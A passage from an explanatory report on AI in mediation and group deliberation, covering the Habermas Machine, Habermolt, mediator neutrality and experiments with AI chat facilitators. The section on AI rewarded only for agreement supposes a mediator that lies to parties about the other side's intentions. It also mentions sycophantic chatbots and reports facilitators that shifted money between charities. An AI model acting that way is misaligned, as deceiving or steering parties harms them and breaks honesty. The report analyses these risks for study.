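| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| International fund for a long-term solution | 93% | 3 |
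| Include civil society in peace talks | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| **To residents of the region** | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

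These figures are high for wartime, but the participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. They probably agreed on much of this beforehand, and without a control group, it's hard to tell how much the process added. It may have helped mainly by showing them how much they already agreed, at a time when many doubted that a joint dialogue could work. The AI also cut drafting time to hours, from the months that such negotiations can take.

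Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the method favors bland statements, because people agree more easily on vague ones. In the table, the demand to end the occupation had the lowest minimum support of all ten statements, and a strict 90% threshold would have removed it, but participants ranked it second of the five messages to residents.

The Alliance combined the five demands to world leaders into a joint letter for its briefings and lobbying, and its member organizations could use the other five in their public messages. Konya and colleagues do not report any government response, or what effect the UN's dialogues had. The evidence so far shows that the method can produce statements both sides accept, but it is unknown whether those statements change anything.

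### What an AI facilitator can take over

Much of the listening can happen at a distance. Bruneau and Saxe got their results through text chat, and in Arizona, software translated every message. An AI could manage the turns, translate, and check a summary of the speaker's words for omissions before the speaker sees it.

It's less clear that an AI could be the listener. The Palestinians in the control group had no partner, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral party's summary would have worked. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive a summary written by a member of the other group, one written by an AI, or one that an AI drafts and a member of the other group corrects and sends. Facilitators could offer the AI's own summary when the two sides refuse to talk if it worked as well as one written by a member of the other group. If it did much worse, an AI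 that fluently reflects everyone's feelings might get in the way by giving the other side less reason to reflect those feelings itself.

The benefits of the soccer leagues will be harder to reproduce in a chat window. The players spent two months depending on one another to win, while an AI can at most suggest a shared task and help people organize it. It could, however, keep in touch with participants for months at low cost, which programs run by people often can't afford.

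Any AI that invites people to describe violence will also need that long contact for safety. In Sierra Leone, researchers measured the harm between 9 and 31 months after the ceremonies, so asking people how they feel at the end of a session would not be enough. Developers should let participants skip the retelling and still take part in the dialogue, and should arrange for a trained person to help anyone who is struggling, including those who only listened. Until they can do that, they would do better to limit their systems to practical disputes, as the Liberian training did.

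## How an AI drafts a statement that a group can accept

A collective dialogue like the one between Israelis and Palestinians has to end in a statement that both sides can sign. Mediators wrote such statements long before AI existed, and one of their methods closely resembles what AI systems now do.

### The single negotiating text

In the single negotiating text, or one-text, procedure, a mediator listens to both sides, writes one text, asks each side what is wrong with it, and rewrites it until further changes stop helping. Each side then says yes or no to the whole text. Neither side has its own draft to defend line by line, as sides tend to do when each brings one. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a guide to the method, explains that the parties act only as critics because people criticize readily and their criticisms reveal their interests.

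In the jersey dispute, a mediator could have drafted a deal with a full refund, both reviews removed and no apologies. The seller might have objected that people who had already read the bad review would still think the shop cheats its customers. In the next draft, the mediator could have added that the buyer would post a short correction. By objecting, the seller would have revealed what mattered most to them without conceding anything to the buyer.

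In *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, Simmons credits the method to Fisher, who described it with William Ury in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. President Jimmy Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Egypt and Israel. Carter recalls in *Keeping Faith* that the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, objected to any American proposal because he thought it would become a focus of disagreement after the summit. Carter drafted one anyway, and both sides accepted a text after 13 days.

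An American participant in the failed Camp David summit of 2000 wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that Carter kept control of the text through more than twenty drafts, while in 2000 the summit "ran us." But the negotiators in 2000 also had to deal with Jerusalem, on which the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, could not make concessions without support from Arab states. The two summits differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much control of the text mattered.

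Whoever writes the draft has considerable influence, so the parties need to know its status. In 1975, a United Nations conference on the law of the sea asked its committee chairmen to write single texts for countries to negotiate from. In a note to the *Informal Single Negotiating Text*, the conference president called them a "procedural device" and a basis for negotiation that did not represent an accepted compromise or prejudice any country's position. AI-drafted statements should carry a similar label until the group's members accept them.

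### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does the drafting and redrafting for a small group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It resembles a mediator who works entirely in caucus, since the members never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

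1. Each of about five members privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They have five minutes and write 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model, called the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election. It repeats the drafting and voting to produce several winners.
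5. The members rank these winners themselves and write private critiques of the one that comes out on top.
6. The machine drafts new statements using the critiques, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

The reward model learned from rankings by earlier participants. It gives each statement a score for each member, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

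P(the member prefers s to t) = e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t))

Here r(s) and r(t) are the member's scores for statements s and t. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the member will prefer s about 73% of the time. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the members' approval. The machine's success therefore depends more on predicting what people will accept than on writing well.

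### How the voting rule decides the winner

Suppose the machine has three candidate statements for a group of five, and predicts these rankings:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | A | B | C |
| Two members | C | B | A |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins, even though two members like it least. (Majorities can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then gives priority to the stronger majorities.)

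A rule that protects the worst-off member picks the candidate whose lowest ranking is highest. A and C are each ranked last by somebody, but nobody ranks B below second, so B wins. However, B is nobody's first choice, and three of the five members prefer A to B.

No calculation can show which result is fairer. A makes sense if the group would normally decide by majority vote. B makes more sense if any member can walk away, as in mediation, or if everyone must live with the text. The minimum score in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue was also a protective rule.

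A designer also has to decide whether the strength of people's preferences should count. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes several rules based on strength that were tried in an earlier version of the machine. They ranged from a utilitarian rule, which weighs everyone's preferences equally, to a Rawlsian rule, which considers only the most dissatisfied member.

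Suppose the three members rate A, B and C at 7, 4 and 1 out of 7, and the other two rate them at 1, 4 and 7. The totals are 23 for A, 20 for B and 17 for C, so adding up the ratings also picks A. But if the two members exaggerate and rate B at 7, its total rises to 26 and it wins. This exaggeration doesn't change the result under the Schulze method, because three members still prefer A to B. But rankings treat a mild preference and a strong one alike.

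The Schulze method also handles near-copies well, which language models produce easily. Suppose the model writes three versions of A, and each of A's supporters prefers a different one. In a simple count of first choices, C would win with two votes because each version of A would get only one. Under the Schulze method, one of the versions of A still wins.

Members can't tell which rule selected a statement by reading it, so the organizers should choose the rule openly, before anyone knows whom it will favor.

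### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in 2023 on a total of 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom across all the experiments. It ran on versions of Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus when the group preferred theirs. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine wrote somewhat longer statements, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarized the group's opinions or whether they included the minority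 view.

This was a test of drafting, and the human drafters were not professional mediators. They could not question the members, and neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism, although redrafting is central to the one-text procedure. The result therefore doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional who can question members and revise drafts. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine needed seconds and the people several minutes.

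Other experiments did include critiques. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People may like a text more just because they worked on it, so the researchers tested another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Members preferred the statements that used the critiques.

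The researchers measured agreement within each group as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue. A group split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one member switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so this gain equals about one extra switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

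In 75 other groups, members read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement, and their agreement did not change. Those groups also wrote no critiques, so the missing statement was not the only difference from the main groups. But in another experiment without critiques, opinions also converged when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. Having a shared draft therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine wrote it.

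Some of the gain came from minority members joining the majority. In discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%. The members were not in a room together, so social pressure is a less likely explanation than it would be in a meeting.

**Minority views in the statements.** The researchers used another language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree." They then estimated how much weight, w, the statement gave to the minority. In simplified form:

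statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minority members made up 29% of these groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. On a scale where the minority is at −1 and the majority at +1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, which is still on the majority's side but closer to the middle. Minority members probably had more to object to in the first draft, which would make the critique round their main protection in this system.

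The measure is rough, because positions calculated from people's written opinions explained only about 41% of the variation in how they rated the issue. A statement can also move toward a minority's position without including the minority's reasons.

The last test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again. The researchers also found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

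An ordinary citizens' assembly also hears from experts and gathers facts, but this one did neither. Its results show that the drafting process works with a more representative public, but not that it can replace an assembly. The direction in which a statement leaned did not predict which way people moved, but a summary can steer a group in other ways that this test would miss.

### Fishkin's trilemma and the case for AI drafting

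Tessler and colleagues begin their 2026 defense of the machine with Fishkin's trilemma. Existing methods usually achieve only two of equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. A national vote treats people equally and lets everyone take part, but it doesn't require deliberation. An online forum can be open to everyone and include plenty of deliberation, but organized interests may dominate it. A deliberative poll combines equality with careful deliberation but is hard to extend to very large groups.

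The defense argues that AI mediation could help with all three. On equality, the voting rule lets designers decide explicitly how much each member counts. That works only if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well, and the researchers warn that it may do worse for people who write in nonstandard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the machine's predictions. This safeguard would be valuable because a member could otherwise lose the simulated election without knowing that the software had mispredicted their preferences.

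A person can combine five opinions but not a thousand. The researchers propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the text at every level.

The 2024 experiments tested groups of only about five, so this is still a proposal. It could underrepresent a minority that is spread thinly across the tables. If two people at every table hold the same view, 200 residents share it, but it might not come through strongly in any table's statement. A second round of critiques from all the residents after the clusters have been combined would give those 200 a chance to object.

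The machine did not check facts, so it could turn five ill-informed opinions into a well-written but ill-informed statement. The researchers suggest adding an AI that answers factual questions from balanced material, as briefings and experts do in a deliberative poll. They also acknowledge that the machine's design assumes people are sincere. If real money or power were at stake, members might learn to exaggerate their opinions to move the draft toward their own views.

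The defense also defines the "common ground" the machine searches for as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't hold it as a deep personal belief. It could be a shared value, or a text saying that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. People could also accept an outcome they dislike as legitimate because the process was fair.

This is a sensible goal, but it is broader than what the 2024 experiments measured. Their endorsement question was whether members personally agreed with the statement, so a statement that accurately described a deep disagreement could easily score lower than a vague, inoffensive one. Developers who want this broader common ground would need to train the reward model on a different question, such as whether the statement correctly describes the member's view and reasons.

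### What the critics object to

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that getting people to approve a statement differs from getting them to understand one another. A well-chosen phrase can win approval from people who still don't know why the others disagree with them. They may even interpret the phrase differently.

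In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe uses Habermas's own theory to question the kind of agreement the machine produces. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse and does not say that deliberation should be structured to reach it. If so, the machine is designed to reach a goal that Habermas, after whom it is named, never recommended.

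Its defenders can reply that the statements did more than win approval, because members' own positions converged after they worked with a shared draft but not when they only read one another's opinions. But people can change their minds without understanding their opponents, so the convergence doesn't show whether members came to understand one another. The broad definition of common ground is a better reply to the critics, but only if developers train their systems to meet it.

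The critics also object that members no longer persuade each other. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design confines people to a private space and reduces their role to producing and evaluating opinions. Sætra thinks people learn what others value through the friction of direct argument. He also points out that the 2024 study did not measure whether members came to trust or respect one another.

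The defense concedes that the process largely lacks trust and empathy between members, which may matter when people have to carry out what they agreed. But it argues that privacy also frees people to say what they think. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Mediators sometimes keep people apart too, as Carter did when he carried his drafts between Begin and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat.

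This objection is much more serious for neighbors or colleagues who have to deal with one another afterwards than for thousands of strangers consulted about a national policy, who lose little because they would never have met anyway. Neighbors or colleagues may need to feel heard by the other side, as the Palestinians in Bruneau and Saxe's experiment did, and with the machine, no one from that side listens to them.

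AI can also help people talk to each other directly. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested to one person in a divisive political chat how to word their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. If a group needs both a statement and a working relationship, it would make sense to hold a conversation like this before drafting.

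### Finding agreement or writing it

An AI can also look for agreement in what people have already written. Enríquez and colleagues prefer this approach because an AI that writes the agreement may take over work that people should do themselves. They argue that what people learn by deliberating helps make an agreement valuable and binding.

Polis is the best-known system of this kind. Participants post short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows participants where the groups agree and disagree, as *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes. Polis limits how much each person can post and doesn't allow direct replies, which makes it harder for a few people to dominate or start a quarrel.

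If the five members in the voting example each approved their top two statements, Polis would show two groups, one approving A and B and the other approving C and B. Everyone could see that both groups support B and that it came from one of the participants.

But Polis can find B only if somebody has written it, and some ideas emerge only in conversation, like the peacebuilders' distinction between justifying and explaining an attack. Tessler and colleagues add that voting on separate short statements loses much of the reasoning behind them. A system that writes its own statements can use that reasoning to build a compromise, but it can also introduce an idea that nobody in the group holds.

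Organizers can combine the two approaches. An AI could read the participants' statements, draft a proposal, and post it for a vote alongside theirs, labeled as machine-written. The group would get a proposal it might have missed, and the organizers could still see who supports it. When no single statement has broad support, the organizers could publish several. Fish and colleagues have developed mathematical guarantees that such a set represents the group's opinions proportionally.

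### When AI representatives deliberate for people

Both kinds of system still need people to read, write and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that delegates most of this to AI. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can join discussions without them, write an opinion on their behalf, propose group statements and rank everyone else's. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement, and recalculates the result whenever somebody changes something. At the time of the report in May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

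The researchers first tested whether the agents expressed their users' individual views by measuring how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts are essentially the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is." Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

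The agents may therefore have written what the language model usually produces on a topic instead of what their users think. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the users did not write their own opinions for comparison. But if the agents tend to write alike, a group can appear to agree before anyone has compared its members' actual opinions.

The researchers then used the opinions from ten deliberations to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, assessed how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The table shows three of the ten methods. Representation is the share of comparisons in which the statement fitted an agent's views better than the baseline did.

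| Method | Representation (OpenAI judge) | Representation (Anthropic judge) | Actionability, 1–5 (OpenAI judge) | Actionability, 1–5 (Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads all opinions and writes a statement (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's agents write and rank statements | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

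Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade representation against actionability, but only the OpenAI judge's scores strongly support this. The conclusion is plausible, because a statement that names a deadline or specifies who should act will lose some supporters. But by the Anthropic judge's scores, the instruction to be specific made the statement much easier to act on and only slightly less representative than the one Habermolt's own method produced. Users did not judge the statements, so it's unclear which AI judge was more accurate.

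The last test measured whether users corrected their agents. Users could edit any opinion, and a weekly email pointed them to an agent's action that might have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users for whom the site's own agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably never looked. When a user corrected the agent's notes, the correction affected future opinions but did not fix similar mistakes in past deliberations.

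In the Habermas Machine, members' critiques gave the minority more weight in the final statement. Habermolt relies on users to notice a problem and come back to fix it, but few do. A safer design would leave an agent's opinion out of the group's result until its user has read and confirmed it, though far fewer opinions would then count.

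## Neutrality, and how a facilitator steers without taking sides

Anyone who drafts a statement for a group decides whose words to keep. A facilitator who only chairs the discussion makes similar choices, such as who speaks first and which remarks to repeat. These choices can change what the group decides, so people expect whoever makes them to be neutral. Mediators use "neutral" to mean at least four different things.

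### Four meanings of neutrality

One meaning of neutrality is having no stake in the outcome, so the mediator in the jersey dispute shouldn't be the seller's cousin. Another is equal treatment, such as giving the buyer and the seller the same time and the same kinds of question. Some mediators use the word to mean that they express no opinion, for example on whether the listing was misleading. Others mean that they support each side in turn, helping the buyer make the complaint as clearly as possible and then helping the seller explain the refusal just as clearly.

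A mediator can be neutral in one sense but not in another. A retired judge with no stake in a sales dispute may still tell the seller that a court would order a refund. A mediator who supports every side in turn may spend longer with a party who struggles to explain themselves, and the other party may see that as favoritism.

American professional standards deal mainly with the first two meanings. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which three professional bodies adopted in 2005, define impartiality as freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice. Mediators must avoid even the appearance of partiality, disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw if they can't be impartial. They also shouldn't accept fees that depend on the result. The standards don't ban opinions altogether, so mediators can still use the evaluative style.

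Some mediators think neutrality is impossible and not worth aiming for. *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* discusses their view and suggests debating whether open partiality should be the ethical standard instead. Even mediators who try to be neutral can favor one side through ordinary decisions about how to run a session.

### The advantage of speaking first

In *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) drew on interviews with 15 mediators and recordings of more than 30 sessions at community programs in western Massachusetts. They found that the first story told tends to frame the whole session. The first speaker presents themselves as reasonable and the other party as in the wrong. The mediator then asks about the issues this story raised, so the second speaker has to answer an accusation before giving their own account. In 24 of 30 sessions, the second speaker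 only denied or refuted the first story.

In the jersey dispute, whoever speaks first sets the topic of the session. The buyer would describe a shop that sent the wrong present for a sick child, while the seller would describe a customer who misread a listing and then attacked the shop's reputation. A mediator could follow up on either story without saying anything unfair and still end up discussing only one side's complaint.

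The count of denials is weak evidence that speaking order matters. The person who brought the complaint usually goes first, and people accused of something tend to deny it whether they speak first or second. A better test would be to choose the first speaker at random and compare the settlements.

*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) shows how a mediator can lose neutrality, using a recorded small-claims mediation in which Sheila said that Doreen had kept her CD player and $250. The mediator opened by asking Sheila, "What's been going on?" Turning to Doreen, the mediator said, "Why don't we give Doreen a chance to respond," and asked for events "as she sees it." The mediator's questions helped Sheila tell her story but mostly challenged Doreen's.

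Doreen eventually asked why the mediator kept saying how stressful this must be for Sheila but never said the same about her. The mediator denied taking sides, began to argue and then ended the session. She was experienced, and nobody had accused her of bias before. The researchers think she may have been trying to help Sheila, who fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a monotone, but Doreen couldn't have known that because the mediator never told her.

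This is one case, and the researchers studied it because someone complained. They didn't try to decide whether the mediator was biased. But the session shows how techniques that mediators learn in training, such as encouraging a hesitant speaker and acknowledging stress, can look like bias when the mediator uses them with only one party.

Reflecting can also steer a session. Cobb's *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* examines stories about violence in 30 of the sessions taped for the neutrality research. In 80% of the sessions where such stories came up, the discussion turned them from claims about rights into statements about needs. For example, "he had no right to hit me" might become "you need to feel safe at home." The second version sounds kinder and is easier to negotiate over, but it leaves out the claim that anybody did wrong. The 80% figure depends on Cobb's interpretation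 of the transcripts. An AI instructed to reflect feelings and interests could easily change people's stories in the same way.

Interaction Institute's *Power and Narrative in Groups and Meetings* points out that the first story told can also frame a group meeting. An AI that keeps a running summary could make this worse by sorting each new comment under headings taken from the first few messages.

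### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to convince Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight, but Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, a similar warning about NATO, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

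*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Russia was close to Serbia, so it had little reason to recommend a concession unless the threat was real. Haig sympathized with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not the threat was real. Kydd argues that a mediator who favors neither side and only wants to prevent war has the same problem as Haig.

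A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a party can either press its demand or concede. If it presses and the opponent yields, the party gains 40. If the opponent fights instead, the war costs the mediator 100. Conceding prevents war but gains the party nothing. The mediator knows more than the party about q, the chance that pressing leads to war, and gives a weight of w to the party's gain. The mediator will advise pressing if:

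w × 40 × (1 − q) > 100 × q

This is the same as:

w > 100q / (40 × (1 − q))

When the chance of war is 0.1, the mediator advises pressing if w is above 10/36, or about 0.28. When the chance is 0.8, w has to be above 80/8, or 10. A mediator whose w is between 0.28 and 10 therefore recommends pressing when the danger is low and conceding when it is high, so the party can learn about the danger from the advice.

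At w = 0, the mediator always recommends conceding, even when the opponent would almost certainly yield, so the party learns nothing from the advice and has no reason to listen. A mediator with w above 10 is equally useless because they always recommend pressing.

In Kydd's full model, the party chooses how much to concede, and the mediator's information is sometimes wrong. To be useful, the mediator must still care about the issue more than some minimum above zero and less than some maximum, but the range between them can be much narrower. In the example behind Kydd's graphs, the mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time. If the opponent is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to fight, the published formulas give a range of about 0.78 to 1.38, where 1 means caring about the issue as much as the party does. A mediator with only slight sympathy for the party would fall below this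 range.

This is an argument against only one kind of neutrality, that of a mediator (w = 0) who doesn't care about the terms but cares a great deal about whether the parties settle. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, note that in a simple bargaining model, a well-informed mediator who cared about neither the terms nor whether the parties settled could credibly tell the truth.

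A side in a conflict can have reason to accept a mediator who favors its opponent. In *Which Side Are You On?*, an earlier version of the paper, Kydd (2002) argues that NATO wanted a mediator who leaned toward Serbia because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious.

### Replies to Kydd, and evidence on biased mediators

Rauchhaus replied with a model in which impartial mediators can be credible, as well as biased ones. As Fey and Ramsay describe it, the model defines bias differently and assumes certain things about what the parties believe and want beforehand.

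Fey and Ramsay think both models skip a harder problem, how the mediator learns the truth. A seller who is privately willing to pay a full refund wants the buyer to believe otherwise, and so has the same reason to mislead a mediator who might tell the buyer. They show that when each party is unsure how much a fight would hurt the other, a mediator who relies only on what the parties say can't improve on direct talks. In their reanalysis of data on 688 disputes between states, mediators who only passed on information and had no independent source for it had no significant effect on whether the dispute ended.

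Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming that the parties are unsure who would win. Each side privately tells an unbiased mediator whether it is strong or weak. When a strong party faces a weak one, the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split. A strong party offered an equal split then can't tell whether its opponent is weak, so it does no better by fighting. To discourage weak parties from claiming to be strong, the mediator must sometimes quit when both sides claim strength, even though this may lead to war. If the mediator can't commit to quitting, mediation may work no better than direct talks.

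Kydd argues in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* that a mediator's desire to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference to the issue. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible because their media are more likely to expose a lie.

The statistical evidence on biased mediators is mixed, and some of it favors impartial mediators. Kydd cites a study by Regan to support his model, in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. But neutral outsiders may be more likely to enter conflicts that were going to last anyway. Kydd also cites Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a country challenging another did worse when it was allied with the mediator, as the model predicts. Kydd concedes that many of these mediators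 were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats instead of information.

Carnevale and Choi's *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* reports laboratory evidence that a mediator who is closer to one side can be effective, especially if they act even-handedly. Parties may tolerate a mediator's sympathies if they can see that the process is fair.

### An AI rewarded only for agreement

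Developers often train language models by rewarding the behavior they want. If they reward an AI mediator only when the parties settle, they have built a mediator with w = 0. It could learn to tell the buyer and the seller that the other is about to walk away, whether or not that is true. Parties who know about the reward should ignore these warnings, but those who don't may give up things they could have kept.

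Human mediators face the same temptation. Those in the jersey experiment earned a bonus only if the parties reached a deal, the kind of arrangement the professional standards discourage.

One response would be to give each party its own AI adviser, since a party can believe a recommendation to concede when it comes from an adviser that shares its interests. But a chatbot that endorses whatever its user did, as in the experiments on sycophancy, may behave like a mediator whose w is too high and recommend pressing when a sensible friend would not.

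A better response is to reward the AI mediator for accuracy. In simulated disputes, developers know what each scripted party would accept, so they can check what the AI tells one party about the other. If the buyer would accept half the money back but the AI tells the seller that the buyer would accept only a full refund, the AI should lose points even if the seller pays. The AI should also be able to end a hopeless mediation without a penalty. Its operator could publish the rules for quitting in advance, which might make the AI's commitment to following them easier to believe than a person's.

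Kydd's argument applies only to advice about the other side's resolve. An AI that asks questions, organizes the agenda and lets the parties judge each other's resolve mostly avoids the problem, but it can still influence the result in less obvious ways.

### How AI facilitators shifted money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI facilitators help groups agree and whether they change what the groups decide. Its two experiments had 879 participants (846 different people, since some took part twice). Groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

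Each group completed three rounds, each with a different set of three charities. Members privately divided a budget among them, discussed it by text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the real donations, so everyone had a reason to look for agreement.

The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all given the same short instructions. The second, with 225 groups, used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarized the discussion, and one with a "principles" facilitator, which looked for problems such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons and tried to fix them. The researchers told both facilitators to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

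**Measuring consensus.** The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between the amounts that members gave to the same charity. D_e is the average squared difference between all the amounts in the group, regardless of charity. The researchers then converted alpha to a score from 0 to 100:

score = (300α + 100) / 4

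Suppose the three members divide their budgets 60/20/20, 40/40/20 and 50/30/20. D_o is about 133 and D_e is 450, so alpha is about 0.70 and the score is about 78. The group would score 100 if all three divisions were identical and 0 if each member gave everything to a different charity.

The table shows the average results of the second experiment.

| | No facilitator | Summarizing facilitator | Principles facilitator |
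|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain in consensus | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in participation | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but groups with the principles facilitator gained slightly less on average than groups with none. Consensus also had little room to increase, since the typical group without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. A facilitator might have made more difference in a harder dispute.

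The facilitators seemed to change where the money went, which the consensus scores alone would not show. Members with the principles facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget than members without a facilitator did, and members with the summarizing facilitator gave it 3.8 points less.

The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. Both shifts had p < 0.001, so they would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A bigger concern is that members of a group influence one another, which the researchers' simple test doesn't account for unless they ran it on group averages. They also compared only the final allocations, so part of the gap could have existed before anyone talked. The steering is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

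Parisi and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on the transcripts. Facilitators often repeated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. If one member suggests 50/50/0 and the facilitator repeats it in a summary, the group has a specific proposal to react to, and it may sound more official than it did in the member's message. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which fits this explanation.

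But the summarizing facilitator repeated proposals most often, and the larger shift came from the principles facilitator, which mostly asked questions. Repetition may therefore be only part of the explanation. The researchers could test the effect of repetition by having a facilitator repeat a randomly chosen member's proposal and seeing whether the group moves toward it.

The facilitators did not make participation more equal, although the principles facilitator had instructions to make room for quiet members. Inequality, measured as the variance in how many messages each member sent, barely changed. Members also wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present.

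Participants still preferred facilitated discussion by a statistically significant margin. Many said the facilitator had included everyone, though their ratings immediately after each round showed no improvement in feeling heard. The preference may also be weaker than it sounds, because two of the three rounds had a facilitator and people choosing at random would usually have picked one. In 239 comments, participants who preferred the round without a facilitator mentioned that their group already agreed. If each comment came from a different person, more than a third of the participants preferred no facilitator.

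The experiments had no human facilitators, so it's unclear whether a person would have steered less. Human facilitators also repeat some proposals and forget others. But thousands of groups could use the same AI, and if it leans in one direction, the effect won't average out as the leanings of thousands of different people might.

### Language models on questions without a right answer

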